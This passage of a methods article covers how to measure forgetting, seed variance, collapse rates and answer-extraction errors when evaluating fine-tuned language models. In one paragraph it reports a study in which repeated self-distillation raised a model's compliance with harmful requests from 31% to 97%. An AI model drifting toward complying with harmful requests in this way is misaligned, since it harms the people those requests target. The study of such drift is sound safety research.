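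A second run of the base model is the most useful control. The evaluator tests the base model twice with different sampling seeds, treats the second run as if it came from a fine-tuned model, and counts the losses as usual. This count is the noise floor, and losses after real fine-tuning are evidence of damage only to the extent that they exceed it.

Subtracting the floor doesn't give an exact count of real losses. If an item's success probability goes from p to q, the chance of a loss is p(1 − q), which exceeds the floor of p(1 − p) by p(p − q). This excess is negative for items that improved. A fine-tune that makes a model more reliable on items it sometimes got right could push total losses below the floor, even if the model can no longer answer other items at all. The net drop avoids this problem because the chance of a loss minus the chance of a gain is exactly p − q.

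#### Selecting items after one lucky run

Some evaluators test the fine-tuned model only on items the base model got right. In the example above, this selection would keep 600 items, 200 of which the base model got right by luck. An unchanged model would get about 500 of the 600 right on the next attempt. Measured accuracy would fall from 100% to 83%, with no gains to offset the losses because the selection had removed every item the base model got wrong.

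Requiring three correct answers out of three helps, but some items still pass by luck. About 450 items would pass, and an unchanged model would then miss about 25 of them. A better method is to select the items with one run and measure the base model's accuracy on them with a fresh run. In the example, both the base model and an unchanged model would score about 500 out of 600 on fresh runs.

#### Greedy decoding

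With greedy decoding, a control that compares the base model with itself may show no losses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) repeated a greedy run of one fine-tuned model, and all 5,156 responses were identical. But if two answers are almost equally probable, the model will keep giving the same one only until some small change makes the other more probable.

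Rounding alone can change a model's answers. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) study methods of making models cheaper to run, some of which should in theory leave every answer unchanged. In practice, computers round numbers at each step, so the result depends on the order of the additions. The same model can therefore answer differently on other hardware, or when the computer processes a request together with different ones. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and others, who found that such changes altered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%.

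Fine-tuning slightly shifts every close choice between tokens, so answers can change from right to wrong or from wrong to right even if it damages nothing. S1.1-3B's nearly equal losses and gains on MATH-500 fit this pattern, but equal amounts of real forgetting and learning would produce the same result. A better control for greedy decoding is to rerun the base model with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different software implementation.

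#### Several attempts per item

An evaluator who can afford more computation can sample each item many times. If the base model gets c out of K attempts right, the estimated chance that the item would be lost between two of its own runs is:

c × (K − c) / (K × (K − 1))

If a model answers an item correctly in 7 out of 10 attempts, the chance that one randomly chosen attempt is correct and a second, different attempt is wrong is 23%. Averaging this chance over all items gives the noise floor without a separate control run. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.3 gives 21%, which is slightly too low because it lets an attempt be compared with itself. Wang warns about this error, which is larger when there are few attempts per item.

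Sampling the fine-tuned model in the same way shows how far each item's success probability has moved. A fall from 9 correct answers out of 10 to 2 is hard to explain by chance, but chance could easily produce a fall from 6 to 4. Any threshold still produces some false losses. If the evaluator counts an item as lost when it falls by at least 4 correct answers out of 10, about 6% of unchanged items with a success probability of 0.5 will be counted as lost. Among 400 such items, that is about 23 false losses, compared with about 100 when each model answers each item only once.

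Repeated attempts also make it possible to detect small net drops. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. Wang calculates that two models at 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach conventional statistical significance if the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging many attempts on each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

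After averaging over attempts, the result still depends on which questions the test happens to contain. A claim about general mathematical ability has to allow for this, because another set of problems might have given a different result. If an evaluator only wants to know whether a model has lost certain facts, removing the variation between attempts is enough, because the claim is only about those facts.

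With enough attempts, even trivial changes become statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Enough sampling would show that they differ, but both would score 100% if the evaluator counted only each model's most frequent answer. The evaluator must therefore decide separately how large a fall in probability counts as a loss.

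### Training seeds and the Greek reasoning study

All the checks so far consider a single fine-tuned model. Training again with the same data and settings but a different seed produces a different model, which may have lost different items.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found how much this can matter while teaching models to reason in Greek. They fine-tuned four models from three families: Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, and NVIDIA's NemotronH-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so they use only about 4 billion of their 21 to 36 billion weights for any one token. When asked questions in Greek, the Qwen base model wrote none of its 1,000 reasoning texts in Greek. After fine-tuning, the released models reasoned in Greek about 98% of the time.

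The researchers trained with rank-32 LoRA for one pass over the data. The full collection had 118,092 examples, almost all in Greek, about half with written-out reasoning and half with direct answers. For most of the reasoning examples, a commercial model solved each problem in Greek, and the researchers kept a solution only if its final answer was correct. They compared several recipes, including training on the reasoning half alone and training on the reasoning half followed by a mixture of both halves. They measured accuracy mainly on 1,000 Greek items in mathematics, common sense and logic, and averaged the scores for the three subjects.

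The researchers spent weeks interpreting small differences between versions of the data. They then trained one Qwen configuration three times, changing only the seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of part of the LoRA correction.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
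| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Every effect of data or recipe that the researchers had inferred from single runs was smaller than that. The base model scored 77.2 on the same test, so a study with one training run could have reported a drop of less than 1 point or of 8.5 points, depending on the seed.

Nearly all of the fall in the second run came from logic. The logic score averages accuracy over three classes of statement: true, false and unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut a model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two classes. After averaging over the classes and again in the overall score, a swing like that moves the overall score by about 7.5 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the swing to a shift in the model's default answer in uncertain cases, from "true" to "unknown",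 rather than a change in its ability to reason. The missing answer lines probably also contributed.

Some measures were more stable. In all three runs the reasoning was in Greek, and its median length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The researchers point out that the language result may partly reflect a ceiling, but a ceiling doesn't explain the stable length. A noise floor for accuracy therefore can't be used for another measure, such as a forget ratio, which needs its own repeated runs.

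One comparison that the seed experiment put in doubt was between selected and random training data. The researchers scored the reasoning examples for signs of real problem-solving, such as backtracking, and trained on the 15,607 that scored highest. They predicted that this would beat a random selection of the same size by more than 2 points, but the result was 69.5 for the selected examples and 69.0 for the random ones.

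#### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two recipes, a developer can train several models with each and compare the averages. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs per recipe:

runs per recipe ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × standard deviation between seeds / difference to detect]²

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 1.28 to a 90% chance of finding a real difference. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40, both more than the researchers had the resources to run.

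The standard deviation is very uncertain because it comes from only three runs. Its 95% interval goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the lower end, 3 runs per recipe would be enough to detect the 6.3-point difference, but at the upper end about 400 would be needed. The three runs are good evidence that a single run can mislead, but weak evidence about the size of the noise floor, especially for other models.

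One effect on accuracy did hold up over many runs. Six Qwen models trained only on the reasoning half averaged 73.6, and nine trained in two phases averaged 66.7. To test this 6.9-point difference, the researchers regrouped the 15 scores into sets of six and nine in all 5,005 possible ways and counted how often the difference was at least as large (permutation test, p = 0.0008).

That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 15 models came from the project's history and also differed in data version. When the researchers regrouped scores only within the same version, only 16 arrangements were possible and the observed one ranked second, giving p = 0.125. With Gpt-OSS the order was reversed, 62.5 against 68.1, though each score came from one run. The effect is plausible for Qwen, but settling the question would require a new experiment with balanced data versions.

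All of these seed results come from one mixture-of-experts model with LoRA. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that the routing between sub-networks might amplify small differences, but they didn't test a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Older results show that dense models also vary. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the accuracies differed by a fraction of a point, but two runs gave different answers to 5% of the questions. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, two runs disagreed on 32% of the items. Each item has two possible answers, so each run was right and the other wrong on about 16% of the items. The model was being trained on these tasks,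 so the figures don't carry over directly to held-out tasks.

### Testing the net drop with paired answers

Once an evaluator has the losses and gains from one fine-tuned model, a paired test can show whether the net drop is larger than chance would explain. The usual choice is McNemar's test, from 1947, which ignores the items on which the two models agree. If fine-tuning did no overall harm or good, each changed item is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. With L losses and G gains, the test statistic is:

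(L − G)² / (L + G)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For 60 losses and 40 gains in 1,000 items, the statistic is 20² / 100 = 4.0, which gives p = 0.046. This result is borderline, and whether it is significant depends on the version of the test. The p-value above is an approximation, and an exact calculation that treats each changed item as a fair coin toss gives p = 0.057. Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact one-sided version, which tests only for damage and gives p = 0.028 here. That is legitimate if the evaluator chose it before seeing the direction of the result.

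The number of changed items matters as much as the net drop. A net drop of 2 points gives a statistic of only 1.3 if it comes from 160 losses and 140 gains, but 20 if it comes from 20 losses and no gains. For the MATH results in *Synthesis by Design*, roughly 455 losses and 130 gains give a statistic of about 180. The fall in accuracy between those two models is therefore certainly more than chance, even if many of the individual losses are not.

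An interval is often more informative than a verdict. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports one for every change after fine-tuning, using this standard error for N items:

standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)² / N) / N

In the example with 60 losses and 40 gains, the net drop has a standard error of 1.0 point and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 3.96 points. If accuracy fell from 70% to 68% and the two accuracies were treated as if they came from different questions, the standard error would be about 2.1 points and the drop would not be statistically significant. In the cross-lingual study, which used 100 questions per comparison, the paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

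Small tests often can't show whether a difference between two models is due to chance. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) compared two versions of a model that detects signs of depression in Bengali comments. On 150 test comments, the version with extra training corrected 17 of the other's errors and made 9 new ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.170). According to the power formula of Kübler and colleagues, a one-sided test needs about 8,600 items to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1-point drop when a tenth of the answers switch between right and wrong. They point out that items whose results never change make a test longer without adding evidence, and they were able to remove almost half of one large benchmark while keeping most of the items whose results did change.

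Testing many abilities also raises the chance of at least one false alarm. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a study of legal questions from Bangladesh, compares base and fine-tuned models in 36 settings with 100 questions each. If nothing had changed, 36 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time. The study uses Holm's adjustment, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 36, or 0.0014, the next below 0.05 / 35, and so on until one fails.

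McNemar's test compares only the number of losses with the number of gains, so 300 of each give a statistic of zero, whether they come from items answered at random or from a model that has lost some knowledge and gained other knowledge. Distinguishing these cases requires either the control that compares the base model with itself or repeated attempts at each item. The test also treats items as independent, so it overstates the evidence when several questions share one passage.

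The test's main limitation is that it compares two particular models, not two ways of training. Among 1,000 items, a difference of 77 correct answers gives a statistic of about 15 even if 400 items changed, which is far above the usual threshold for significance. Yet a gap of about that size separated two runs of the same recipe in the Greek study. Repeating the training doesn't show that a result would hold on new data, a limit that *BanglishDepYT* notes for its own improvement, which was stable across seeds. To claim that a training method causes forgetting, a researcher needs both enough items and several trained models.

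## Detecting degenerate outputs and computing a collapse rate

A collapse rate is the share of outputs, checkpoints or training runs that meet a fixed definition of collapse. For outputs, an evaluator runs a detector on every output and divides the number of degenerate outputs by the total. A rate for checkpoints also needs a rule for when a checkpoint has collapsed, for example when more than 5% of its outputs are degenerate. A rate for training runs needs a further rule for when a run has collapsed, because a run may pass that threshold once and recover, or pass it only at the end.

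The invented figures below give the share of degenerate outputs at five checkpoints in each of four training runs, with the same number of outputs tested at every checkpoint.

| Run | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 4% | 8% | 30% | 90% |
| D | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

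Across all 20 checkpoints, 8.3% of the outputs are degenerate, compared with 25% at the four final checkpoints. With a threshold of 5% degenerate outputs, 5 of the 20 checkpoints have collapsed, but with a threshold of 50% only 1 has. At the 5% threshold, three of the four runs collapsed at some point, two were collapsed at the end, and one stayed collapsed for at least two checkpoints in a row. Depending on the definition, a report on these runs could truthfully give a collapse rate of 5%, 8%, 25%, 50% or 75%.

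Someone who will use one finished model needs that checkpoint's rate of degenerate outputs, while choosing a training method requires the fraction of runs that collapsed. Run C alone produced 80% of the degenerate outputs in the table, so the method fails badly in occasional runs, but an average over outputs makes it look slightly faulty in every run.

### One bad test or a lasting failure

A robotics study shows how much the rule for checkpoints matters. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model that controls a simulated robot. It tests the model on seven tasks after every 20 rounds of training, with 30 attempts per task, and counts a task as collapsed when its success rate falls below half of its starting value. The counting problem is the same as for degenerate text,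 although the collapse here is in the model's ability to do a task.

They fixed four definitions of collapse in advance. The main one pools the last five tests. The others use the last test alone, any two tests in a row, or any single test during training. The table shows how many of the seven tasks collapsed in four of their nine main runs. The runs differ in how they set the exploration noise, the random variation that makes the robot try new movements.

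| Run | Last five tests pooled | Last test | Two tests in a row | Any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, seed 1337 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Fixed noise, seed 2337 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fixed noise, seed 3337 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptive noise, seed 3337 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the three fixed-noise runs had a collapsed task under the pooled definition, and all three did under the any-test definition. The comparison between methods depends less on the definition than these counts do. Adaptive noise had the fewest collapsed tasks under all four definitions, and a third method, in which the model learns its own noise level, had the most.

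Chance explains some of the gap between definitions. Suppose a task starts at 65% success and settles at 50%, well above the threshold of 32.5%. If each test has 30 attempts, the task will still score below the threshold in about 2% of tests. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one such low score is about 19% for one task and 78% for a group of seven such tasks. Requiring two low tests in a row cuts the chance for a single task from 19% to about 0.4%, and pooling 150 attempts cuts it to less than 1 in 100,000.

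The drawback is that the stricter rules react late. In the first fixed-noise run, all seven tasks were below the threshold at the last test, but the pooled count was only four because it included earlier, better results.

### Excluding collapsed models

A threshold can also determine which models appear in the results. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models by self-distillation, in which a model is given extra text, such as a cue, and learns to make the same predictions without it. With just the word "Excellent" as the cue, repeated rounds raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3 14B complied with from 31% to 97%. With enough training, the models produced degenerate text, for instance by echoing the cue. The researchers left out every model with more than 5% degenerate outputs so that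 broken text couldn't distort the safety judge's scores.

The exclusion rule makes sense for the study's question, which was about safety, but it means the results describe only models that had not yet collapsed. If a training method caused nine out of ten checkpoints to collapse and a study reported only the tenth, readers would see a healthy model. A study with an exclusion rule also needs to report how many checkpoints it excluded.

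A single reply can also move a model across the cut-off. In a set of 151 replies, the size the researchers used to choose among checkpoints, 7 degenerate replies make 4.6% and 8 make 5.3%. The 95% interval for 7 out of 151 runs from 2.3% to 9.3%, so a model just inside the cut-off may well have a true rate above it.

### Detecting repetition

The most common detector counts repeated n-grams, which are sequences of *n* neighbouring words. Its score is:

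repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams / number of all n-grams)

If a model writes "the cat sat" three times, the nine words form 8 two-word sequences, or bigrams, but only 3 different ones: "the cat", "cat sat" and "sat the". The score is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625. A sentence with no repeated bigrams scores 0. Longer sequences are usually better, because any long text repeats pairs such as "of the". Many studies use four-word sequences and call the score seq-rep-4, a measure from Welleck and colleagues (2019).

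The evaluator then has to choose a score above which a reply counts as degenerate. The same loop can fall on either side of this threshold, depending on how long the model was allowed to generate. "The cat sat" scores 0.4 when written twice, 0.90 when written ten times and 0.99 when written a hundred times, so only the last two count as degenerate at a threshold of 0.5.

A detector that measures repeated bigrams gives random strings of letters a perfect score because they never repeat. It can't score a one-word reply, which contains no bigrams. If a 900-word answer ends in a 100-word loop, the good part keeps the average repetition low, so it helps to score the end of each reply separately. The detector can also flag multiplication tables, program code and contracts, which legitimately repeat themselves.

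Compression offers a similar test without a choice of *n*. A file compressor replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier copy, so a looping text shrinks far more than a normal one. The entropy rate expresses the same idea in bits per word. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, estimates it from the text alone. For each position, his method finds the shortest sequence starting there that has not already occurred earlier in the text. With n words, the estimate is:

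entropy rate = n × log₂ n / (sum of the lengths of these sequences)

In the cat example, the first three lengths are 1, because each word is new. The next three are 4, because "the cat sat" has occurred before but "the cat sat the" has not. The end of the text limits the last three to 2, 1 and 0. The sum is 18, which gives an estimate of 1.6 bits per word. The estimate for nine different words would be 3.2 bits per word.

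Mitchell used entropy rate to choose training data in a study of model collapse over generations. After six generations, a Llama model's texts had an entropy rate of 0.79 bits per word when he picked the training documents at random, and 1.43 when he picked those with the highest entropy rate. The comparison is partly biased towards the second method because he selected and evaluated with the same measure, but vocabulary also grew by 30% and repetition fell by 19%.

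The method has two drawbacks for judging individual replies. Short texts score too high, because their early words have little earlier text to match. Mitchell therefore used only the first 1,500 words of each document and discarded anything shorter. Doing the same with replies would exclude most answers to test questions and miss any loop that starts after the first 1,500 words. Normal scores also differ by subject. Scientific prose is more uniform than fiction or conversation, so a single threshold would flag it more often.

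### Length limits, empty replies and the wrong language

A looping model usually doesn't stop by itself, so evaluators also count the replies that reach the token limit without giving an answer. This count is objective, but it can include long chains of reasoning as well as loops. In the Greek study, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the Qwen base model left 670 of 1,000 answers unfinished with a limit of 1,536 tokens and scored 20.8. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2. A collapse rate based on unfinished answers would have been 67% at the lower limit, even though the model was capable of the task.

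Rerunning only the unfinished replies with a much higher token limit helps to separate slow answers from true loops, because only the slow answers will eventually end. The evaluator also needs to check whether fine-tuning changed how many tokens the same content takes. Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used, so a model that switches from English to Greek reasoning can write fewer than half as many words within the same limit. The rule also misses a model that loops after giving its answer, since the reply does contain one.

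Empty replies are the easiest to detect, by removing whitespace and counting the remaining characters. A check for empty text alone would miss the one-character replies that Vishnubhotla and colleagues found. Any minimum length has to fit the task, because "B" is a complete answer to a multiple-choice question but a failed answer to a request for an explanation.

Faults in the test software cause some empty replies. With GPT-OSS, one way of asking the model not to reason left the answer field empty and put the text in a separate reasoning field. Conversely, after one kind of training in the Greek study, the reasoning field was empty on 23.6% of items where the prompt asked for reasoning, because the model answered directly. Counting those replies as empty would be wrong, so anyone reporting a collapse rate has to specify which field it refers to.

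To detect outputs in the wrong language, Kirouane and Petrocheilos removed code and formulas, then counted a text as Greek if at least 90% of the remaining letters were Greek. This works because Greek has its own alphabet. Distinguishing Spanish from English would require a program that identifies languages. Measuring the share of Greek letters across a whole text can also miss a short switch in the middle, so the researchers labelled individual sentences by hand in about 150 reasoning texts per condition.

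A reply in the wrong language isn't necessarily degenerate. The Qwen base model reasoned about Greek questions in a mix of Greek and English but still answered most of them correctly. Wrong-language replies belong in a separate count unless the text is also unusable.

### Perplexity under another model

Repetition scores can't detect gibberish, but a language model can, because it finds gibberish hard to predict. The usual measure is perplexity:

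perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A detector based on perplexity needs both an upper and a lower limit, because gibberish has high perplexity and loops have low perplexity. After a few repetitions of a loop, the scoring model predicts the next repetition with near certainty. The scoring model also needs to stay the same throughout the study. The fine-tuned model is a poor choice because it may give its own loops a high probability.

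Gambetta and colleagues used perplexity to rank training documents, not to flag single replies. Fine-tuning on the documents with the lowest perplexity made the later degeneration worse. Perplexity is hard to use for flagging replies mainly because it also depends on the subject. Mitchell studied a closely related measure, a Llama base model's average uncertainty about the next token, and found that it differed by up to 7 bits between topics but hardly at all between texts on the same topic. A fluent reply about an obscure subject may therefore score worse than a poor one about a familiar subject. Comparing each reply with the base model's reply to the same prompt partly solves this problem.

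### Judges with a rubric

A judge can apply a description of degenerate text that would be hard to turn into a formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues published the full rubric for their judge, which must answer with one word, "COHERENT" or "DEGENERATE". It may answer "DEGENERATE" only if the text is empty, consists of punctuation, repeats the same word or phrase for most of its length, is unreadable gibberish, or breaks off at the very beginning.

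The rubric is useful mostly because of its exemptions. Coherent text includes "short answers, lists, or hashtags", "a list that happens to repeat one or two of its items" and "text that is merely repetitive in style but still readable and informative". Text also doesn't count as degenerate just because it is harmful, offensive or a refusal. Without these exemptions, a judge might let the content affect its rating of coherence.

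The rubric doesn't mention program code or recurring technical terms. Both can look like mechanical repetition, so an evaluator who tests programming or legal tasks would have to add exceptions for them. The judge also sees the reply without the prompt, and the rubric accepts short text, so a bare "B" in response to a request for an essay would probably pass. A reply that loops for the last third of its length would probably pass too, because the repetition has to fill most of the text.

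*Reasoning Quality Matters* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the same model with three judges and with seq-rep-4. The model began as an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers for use in search. Training it for this purpose had ruined its ability to write, and the judges rated at least 99.9% of its outputs degenerate. After supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, they rated between 2.8% and 3.9% degenerate, and seq-rep-4 fell from 99.4% to 3.3%.

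The two figures are close but have different units. The judges' figure is a share of outputs, while seq-rep-4 is a share of the word sequences inside them. An average seq-rep-4 of 3.3% could mean that every output repeats itself a little, or that 1 in 30 is nothing but a loop. The comparison confirms that both methods can tell a broken model from a working one. To find out whether they agree on borderline cases, the evaluator would have to compare their results output by output.

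All of these detectors miss text that is fluent but useless. Gong and colleagues count such cases separately as "semantic collapse", and give the example of a search model whose reasoning confuses coral reefs with the Coral Reef Casino. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the same weakness in an automatic scoring rule they wrote for later training. They tested the rule on 28 kinds of deliberately bad output, and an early version gave full marks to fluent reasoning that contained no calculation. Researchers could test any collapse detector in a similar way before using it, with invented loops, gibberish and empty replies alongside valid lists and code.

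### Why repetition scores follow length

Long texts repeat more words than short ones even when nothing is wrong with them, and fine-tuning often changes the length of replies. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried three definitions of looping and found that all of them mostly tracked length. The correlation between a per-token rate and the number of words ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the model. Counting repetition inside a fixed-size window did no better. For models whose reasoning was shorter than the window, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.95, because the window contained the whole text.

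The researchers withdrew their earlier conclusion that their fine-tuned model looped 29 times less than its base, because the fine-tuned model also wrote far less, with a median of 150 words of reasoning compared with 1,010. They then adopted a rule to redefine or drop any measure of behaviour whose correlation with length was 0.6 or more. The rule removed three of their seven original measures.

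This rule helps prevent false claims, but a detector that works can also fail it. Suppose 10% of replies loop until they reach a limit of 2,000 words, and the rest have around 200 words. A detector that identified loops perfectly would have a correlation of nearly 1 with length, so it would fail the rule. A high correlation therefore leaves open whether the measure has picked up looping or length on that data. Reading a sample of flagged replies would settle this, as would comparing flagged and unflagged replies of similar length.

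Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared the length of models' reasoning on each question rather than measuring loops. They took the questions that at least 80% of their models answered correctly and calculated the median reasoning length for each. A model "overruns" on a question if its reasoning is at least three times that median. The base model overran on 98.0% of these easy questions, and the fine-tuned models on 0.2% to 12%.

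The comparison controls for question difficulty, which an overall average would not. But the median comes mostly from fine-tuned models that write briefly, and the base model's typical reasoning was more than six times as long as theirs. The base model could therefore overrun on nearly every question without ever looping. Although the measure is good evidence of wasted words, it is poor evidence of collapse, especially since the base model was at least as accurate.

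### Loops with correct content

A loop can also consist of correct statements. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to summarise financial reports. One version, trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing, repeated the same sentence pattern up to the length limit on all 27 synthetic inputs. The repeated figures were mostly correct and came from the input. A repetition score would have flagged every one of these summaries, although a check of the numbers alone would have found few errors.

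The loops also distorted the study's main measure. This version invented amounts of money in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 82.5% for a version trained on 1,000 examples of the same kind. Li and Liu warn against reading the lower figure as greater reliability, because a model that fills its whole reply with one repeated sentence has fewer opportunities to invent anything.

The collapse rate also depends strongly on the test inputs. The same model looped only occasionally or hardly at all on excerpts from real company filings. The full test has 160 synthetic inputs and 80 real ones. If the model looped on every synthetic input and no real ones, its collapse rate would be 67% on the full test, 100% on the synthetic inputs and zero on the real ones. Li and Liu suggest that the model had learned the sentence structure of its training examples too well, which would explain why it looped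 on inputs that resembled them. If so, a test on unrelated held-out tasks might not reveal the problem.

They propose a repetition penalty as a remedy, a decoding setting that lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. However, in the Greek study, a repetition penalty suppressed the loops in both models but lowered the base model's accuracy by 0.4 points and the fine-tuned model's by 9.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the base model loops when it has no content to generate, whereas repetition is part of how the fine-tuned model reasons.

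That is one possible explanation, but the repetition penalty may also have affected Greek reasoning more, because Greek words break into more tokens than English ones. The penalty acts on every token that recurs, including the numbers in a calculation and the words of a required answer line. The paper doesn't give the penalty's strength, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. Because a repetition penalty can lower both the collapse rate and the accuracy, the two need to be measured on the same run.

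### What a reported collapse rate must state

A usable report could look like this invented example: "At the final checkpoint, 62 of 1,000 replies to held-out questions were degenerate, compared with 11 for the base model. We took one reply per question at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 4,096 tokens and no repetition penalty. We counted a reply as degenerate if it was empty or if more than half of its four-word sequences were repeats. Over five training runs, the share of degenerate replies ranged from 0.4% to 31%, and two runs ended above 5%."

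The decoding settings belong in the report because the same weights can loop under one setting and not under another. Holtzman and colleagues (2020), cited by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, found that greedy decoding is prone to repetition. Li and Liu used greedy decoding, so their count of 27 loops may be higher than users would see with sampled replies. The most informative setting to test is the one people will use, with greedy decoding as an additional stress test.

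Readers need the base model's collapse rate to tell whether fine-tuning caused the collapse. Gong and colleagues' embedding model was almost completely collapsed before fine-tuning repaired it. Their 3% collapse rate after fine-tuning would look like damage if reported alone. As with accuracy, comparing the two models' replies to each prompt gives more detail than comparing their totals.

A report of zero degenerate replies should include the sample size, because even if none of 200 replies is degenerate, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. When collapse is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. Suppose 1% of replies are degenerate, and the detector finds 90% of them but also flags 2% of the normal ones. The measured rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged replies will be normal. The simplest way to check for both false positives and missed cases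 is to read the flagged replies and a random sample of the others by hand.

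## Extracting answers from free text: format violations and scorer faults

If a reply is neither degenerate nor a refusal, an evaluator still has to extract the answer before marking it. The extractor is usually a short program that matches character patterns, so its result depends on the answer's format as well as its content.

Suppose a prompt asks how many grams there are in 17.5 kilograms and tells the model to finish with a line that starts with "Answer:". The model explains the conversion, then writes "Answer: 17,500 g." with a full stop. A typical program handles the response in four steps.

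1. It looks for the requested line and takes everything after the marker, which is "17,500 g."
2. If the line is missing, it falls back to a looser search of the whole response, perhaps for the phrase "the answer is" or for the last number.
3. It normalises what it found by removing the full stop, the unit and the comma, which leaves 17500.
4. It compares the result with the reference answer, either as text or as a number.

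The fallback search is especially risky. If the model had left out the line and ended with "17,500 grams, since each kilogram has 1,000", the program would extract the last number, 1,000, and mark a correct response wrong.

### When the last option mentioned wins

A scorer can also mark a correct multiple-choice answer wrong. Suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the air, and the options are A (oxygen), B (nitrogen), C (carbon dioxide) and D (argon). A model replies, "The answer is B. Oxygen (A) comes second, argon (D) makes up about 1%, and there is very little carbon dioxide (C)." A program that keeps the last option mentioned extracts C and marks the response wrong. It would have marked the response correct if the model had written only "The answer is B."

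Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a scorer of this kind in their study of Greek reasoning. Their prompts asked for a final line with the chosen letter, but the scorer searched the whole response without giving that line priority. It penalised any model that went on to explain why the other options were wrong. On one set of questions, this gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, which was 18 standard errors from zero. A significance test would not have caught the error, because it tests only whether chance could explain a difference, and this scorer made the same mistake every time. The researchers removed the artefact by anchoring the search, so that the scorer read the requested line first and looked elsewhere only if it was missing.

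In that case the fault favoured the fine-tuned model and could have hidden real forgetting. If fine-tuning instead makes a model wordier, the same scorer will falsely indicate forgetting.

Some widely used scoring code has a similar fallback. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options labelled A to J, comes with a program that first looks for the words "answer is" and a letter. *ABCD* (2026) describes how the program takes the last standalone letter from A to J if its earlier searches fail. This last search also matches the English words "I" and "A", so a response that ends with "I am not sure" can count as choosing option I.

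*ABCD* replaced this step with a search for the full text of an option. The first search found an answer in more than 95% of responses for most of the models tested, but in only about 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. The fallback rules therefore decided many more of the marks for those two. If the study found no answer at all, it picked an option at random, which adds chance losses and gains.

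A loose search can still work well. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) used one on mathematics answers, and a manual check of every item found no case where it picked the wrong number. But that check covers only the responses in that study, and fine-tuning produces new ones.

### Why the errors differ before and after fine-tuning

Because fine-tuning changes the length, wording and format of answers, the same extractor can have different error rates for the base model and the fine-tuned model. Suppose both models answer 70% of the questions correctly and the extractor never accepts a wrong answer. If it recognises 95% of the base model's correct answers but only 85% of the fine-tuned model's, measured accuracy falls 7 points, from 66.5% to 59.5%, with no change in ability.

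Equal error rates before and after fine-tuning would remove the false drop in accuracy, but some items would still be falsely counted as forgotten. Suppose the model has forgotten nothing and the extractor misses a random 10% of correct answers both before and after fine-tuning. The net drop is zero on average, but about 10% of the items scored correct for the base model are scored wrong after fine-tuning, so the forget ratio is about 10%. The ratio would be lower if the extractor missed the same items both times, for instance because their reference answers have an awkward form.

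In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured how much one extractor's accuracy can vary between models. They ran 36 models on 15 tests and told each to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They scored the responses with a pattern-matching program and with a large language model, which had agreed with human graders on 97.5% of a sample. The table shows how far the program's scores were from the language model's in six cases, in percentage points.

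| Model and type of test | Error in the score | Due to unreadable answer lines | Due to failed comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
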